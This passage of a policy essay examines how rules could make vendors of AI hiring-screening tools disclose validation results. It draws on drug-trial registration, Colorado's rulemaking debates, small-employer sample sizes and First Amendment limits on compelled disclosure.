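| Proposal | What the public would see | Who would check | Would the random tool stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
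| Ajunwa | A certification mark | The EEOC or a non-governmental body | Only if the certifier tested validity |
| Civil Rights Standards | Audit summaries that cover validity | Licensed auditors and an agency | Yes |
| No Robot Bosses Act | Yearly bias results | An independent tester, for bias | Not from the public results |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Aggregate findings and a limited public database | The company, then the FTC | Possibly to the FTC |

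### Choosing which study to publish

A rule that requires a validation study can still fail if the vendor chooses which study to publish. Suppose the random tool's vendor runs 20 studies at different employers, with 50 people in each. The true correlation is zero, but small samples vary, and the best of the 20 will typically show a correlation of about 0.27. There is about a 40% chance that at least one study will favour the tool and be statistically significant by the usual standard. The vendor could publish that study with every detail correct, and readers would think the tool worked.

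To catch this, a rule would need to combine several requirements:

1. The vendor registers each study before it knows the result, and states the job, the outcome and the planned number of people.
2. It reports every registered study, with the uncorrected correlation overall and for each group.
3. If it has no study for a job it markets the tool for, it has to say so.
4. Someone the vendor didn't choose can check the underlying records.

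The third requirement costs almost nothing and removes the advantage of never having tested. Colorado's Department of Law asked about a similar requirement when it proposed its rules.

### What happened with drug trials

Medicine has tried both proof before sale and public registration. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) substantial evidence that a drug works before they can sell it. But for decades, doctors and patients mainly saw the evidence published in journals.

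*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the FDA's reviews of 74 trials. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

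A 2007 law therefore requires sponsors to register most drug trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and usually to report the results there within a year of collecting the main data. Registration seems to make reported results less favorable. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, after registration became standard for such trials. Registration may not be the only reason, since later treatments also had to improve on better existing care.

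Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for 64% of 4,209 trials, but on time for only 41%. The FDA could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone.

Still, researchers could calculate those percentages because the register listed the trials that were required to report results. Nobody could calculate compliance with New York City's audit law in the same way, because no list shows which employers use a covered tool. A register would therefore be useful even if many vendors ignored their deadlines.

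The comparison with drugs has limits. A pill stays the same from one patient to the next, while a vendor may update its model every month or build a new one for each client. The FDA has faced this problem with AI medical devices, and lets their makers get some future changes approved in advance. Researchers can also give patients a drug or a placebo at random, but few employers would hire people at random to test a screening tool.

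The case for banning sales until a vendor proves its tool works is also weaker for hiring software. Most employers would otherwise rely on recruiters, whose unstructured interviews need no approval and predict performance rather badly. A long approval process could keep a better method off the market. Registering studies wouldn't delay anyone, so that part of the comparison still applies.

### Trade secrets and gaming

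The US Chamber of Commerce and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) took opposite sides on Colorado's rules. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), EPIC asked the state to make employers describe how a tool weighs different information, the data behind it, and how it is tested. EPIC argued that a notice too vague to act on helps people no more than having no notice. It also wanted risk assessments before employers use a tool. In October, EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would still let employers "avoid responsibility" for harm.

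Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, objected to a draft rule that would make employers name the sources of an applicant's data, including specific data brokers and schools. He asked that employers disclose only the categories of sources. He also argued that disclosing scores "creates competitive harm and fraud risk". CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, similarly warned in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) that naming sources could reveal trade secrets and help people manipulate a system's inputs.

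These objections are partly right about disclosing weights. If applicants learn that a tool rewards the phrase "product manager", many will add it to their résumés, and the tool will become less accurate. But knowing that a tool's scores correlated at 0.25 with first-year sales among 300 people doesn't help an applicant get a higher score or a competitor copy the model.

Much of the argument in Colorado was therefore about information that wouldn't expose a bad tool. The random tool's vendor could truthfully describe its data and testing procedures without revealing that the tool was bad, because EPIC's list for the notice included the procedures but not the results. EPIC still had a good reason for its list, because applicants need to know what data an employer used before they can correct mistakes in it.

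If an auditor needs to see the model, the vendor can file it confidentially. Under the Civil Rights Standards, vendors would publish their results and file their code confidentially with the agency. Confidential filing works only if the agency has people who read the files, but outsiders may eventually benefit too. Turner and colleagues, for example, could identify the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA had reviewed them all.

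Vendors can also game a rule. The ACLU column *Why Meaningful Algorithm Auditing Is Key to Protecting Civil Rights* (Creators) warns that carelessly designed audits "can be gamed to present a misleading picture". For example, if a rule accepted only supervisors' ratings as the outcome, vendors might build tools that find the people supervisors like. Requiring a second outcome, such as sales or safety incidents, would make this harder, and so would registering both outcomes in advance.

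### Small vendors and small employers

Cost is a more serious objection, since most of the 18 vendors in the 2019 study were small. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules before the first obligations took effect. A requirement to publish validity results would need such an analysis even more.

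The Civil Rights Standards would be especially expensive to follow, because they count the same job at two employers as two positions. A vendor with 100 clients that each use its tool for five jobs would need 500 audits before launch and 500 more every year.

Lawmakers often limit the cost of a rule by exempting small companies, but exempting small vendors could exempt most of the market. A vendor with 20 staff can screen a million applicants. The Standards let employers with fewer than 100 workers keep simpler records but require full records from vendors of any size. A threshold based on the number of applicants a tool screens would make more sense than one based on the vendor's size.

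Small employers also hire too few people to measure a tool's quality reliably. A study needs about 120 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.10. An employer that hires 40 people and observes a correlation of 0.30 gets a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.56, so it can't rule out that the tool does no better than picking at random.

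If ten such employers each calculate a correlation and average the results, the interval narrows to about 0.20 to 0.39. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) already encourages employers to run cooperative studies, and it sets conditions for using validity evidence from elsewhere, including that the jobs are similar.

### When validity differs between employers

Vendors that adapt their assessments to each client can fairly object that they have no single validity to disclose. Raghavan and Barocas add that a tool that works in a city may not work in a rural area, and conclude that no selection procedure can be "universally valid". Raghavan and colleagues explain that combining data from several companies makes an estimate more stable but less suited to any one client's needs.

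A vendor could instead publish one line for each client, without the client's name:

| Client | Job | People | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Call centre sales | 210 | 0.27 |
| B | Call centre sales | 90 | 0.12 |
| C | Warehouse | 160 | 0.03 |
| D | Warehouse | – | No study |

These figures are invented, but a warehouse manager could learn more from a real list like this than from an average of all the clients. The list would also expose the random tool, because about half of its correlations would be negative. If ten clients ran studies, the chance that all ten correlations would be positive is about 1 in 1,000 for the random tool. For a tool with a true correlation of 0.25, and 40 people per client, the chance is more than 1 in 2. The comparison works only if the list is complete, so it depends on registration too.

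### Can a state make vendors publish this?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. xAI has challenged Colorado's AI law partly on the ground that it compels speech, and the case is still undecided.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states more freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising. Courts disagree about how far that freedom goes. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The court thought those reports would force the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

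By that reasoning, a state takes a bigger legal risk by making a vendor describe how its product might be unfair than by making it report a sample size and a correlation. The vendor may disagree with the state about what unfairness is, whereas those figures are much closer to plain facts. Vendors could still argue that choosing job performance as the outcome is controversial, but that argument would be awkward for a company that advertises its tool as a way to find people who will perform well.
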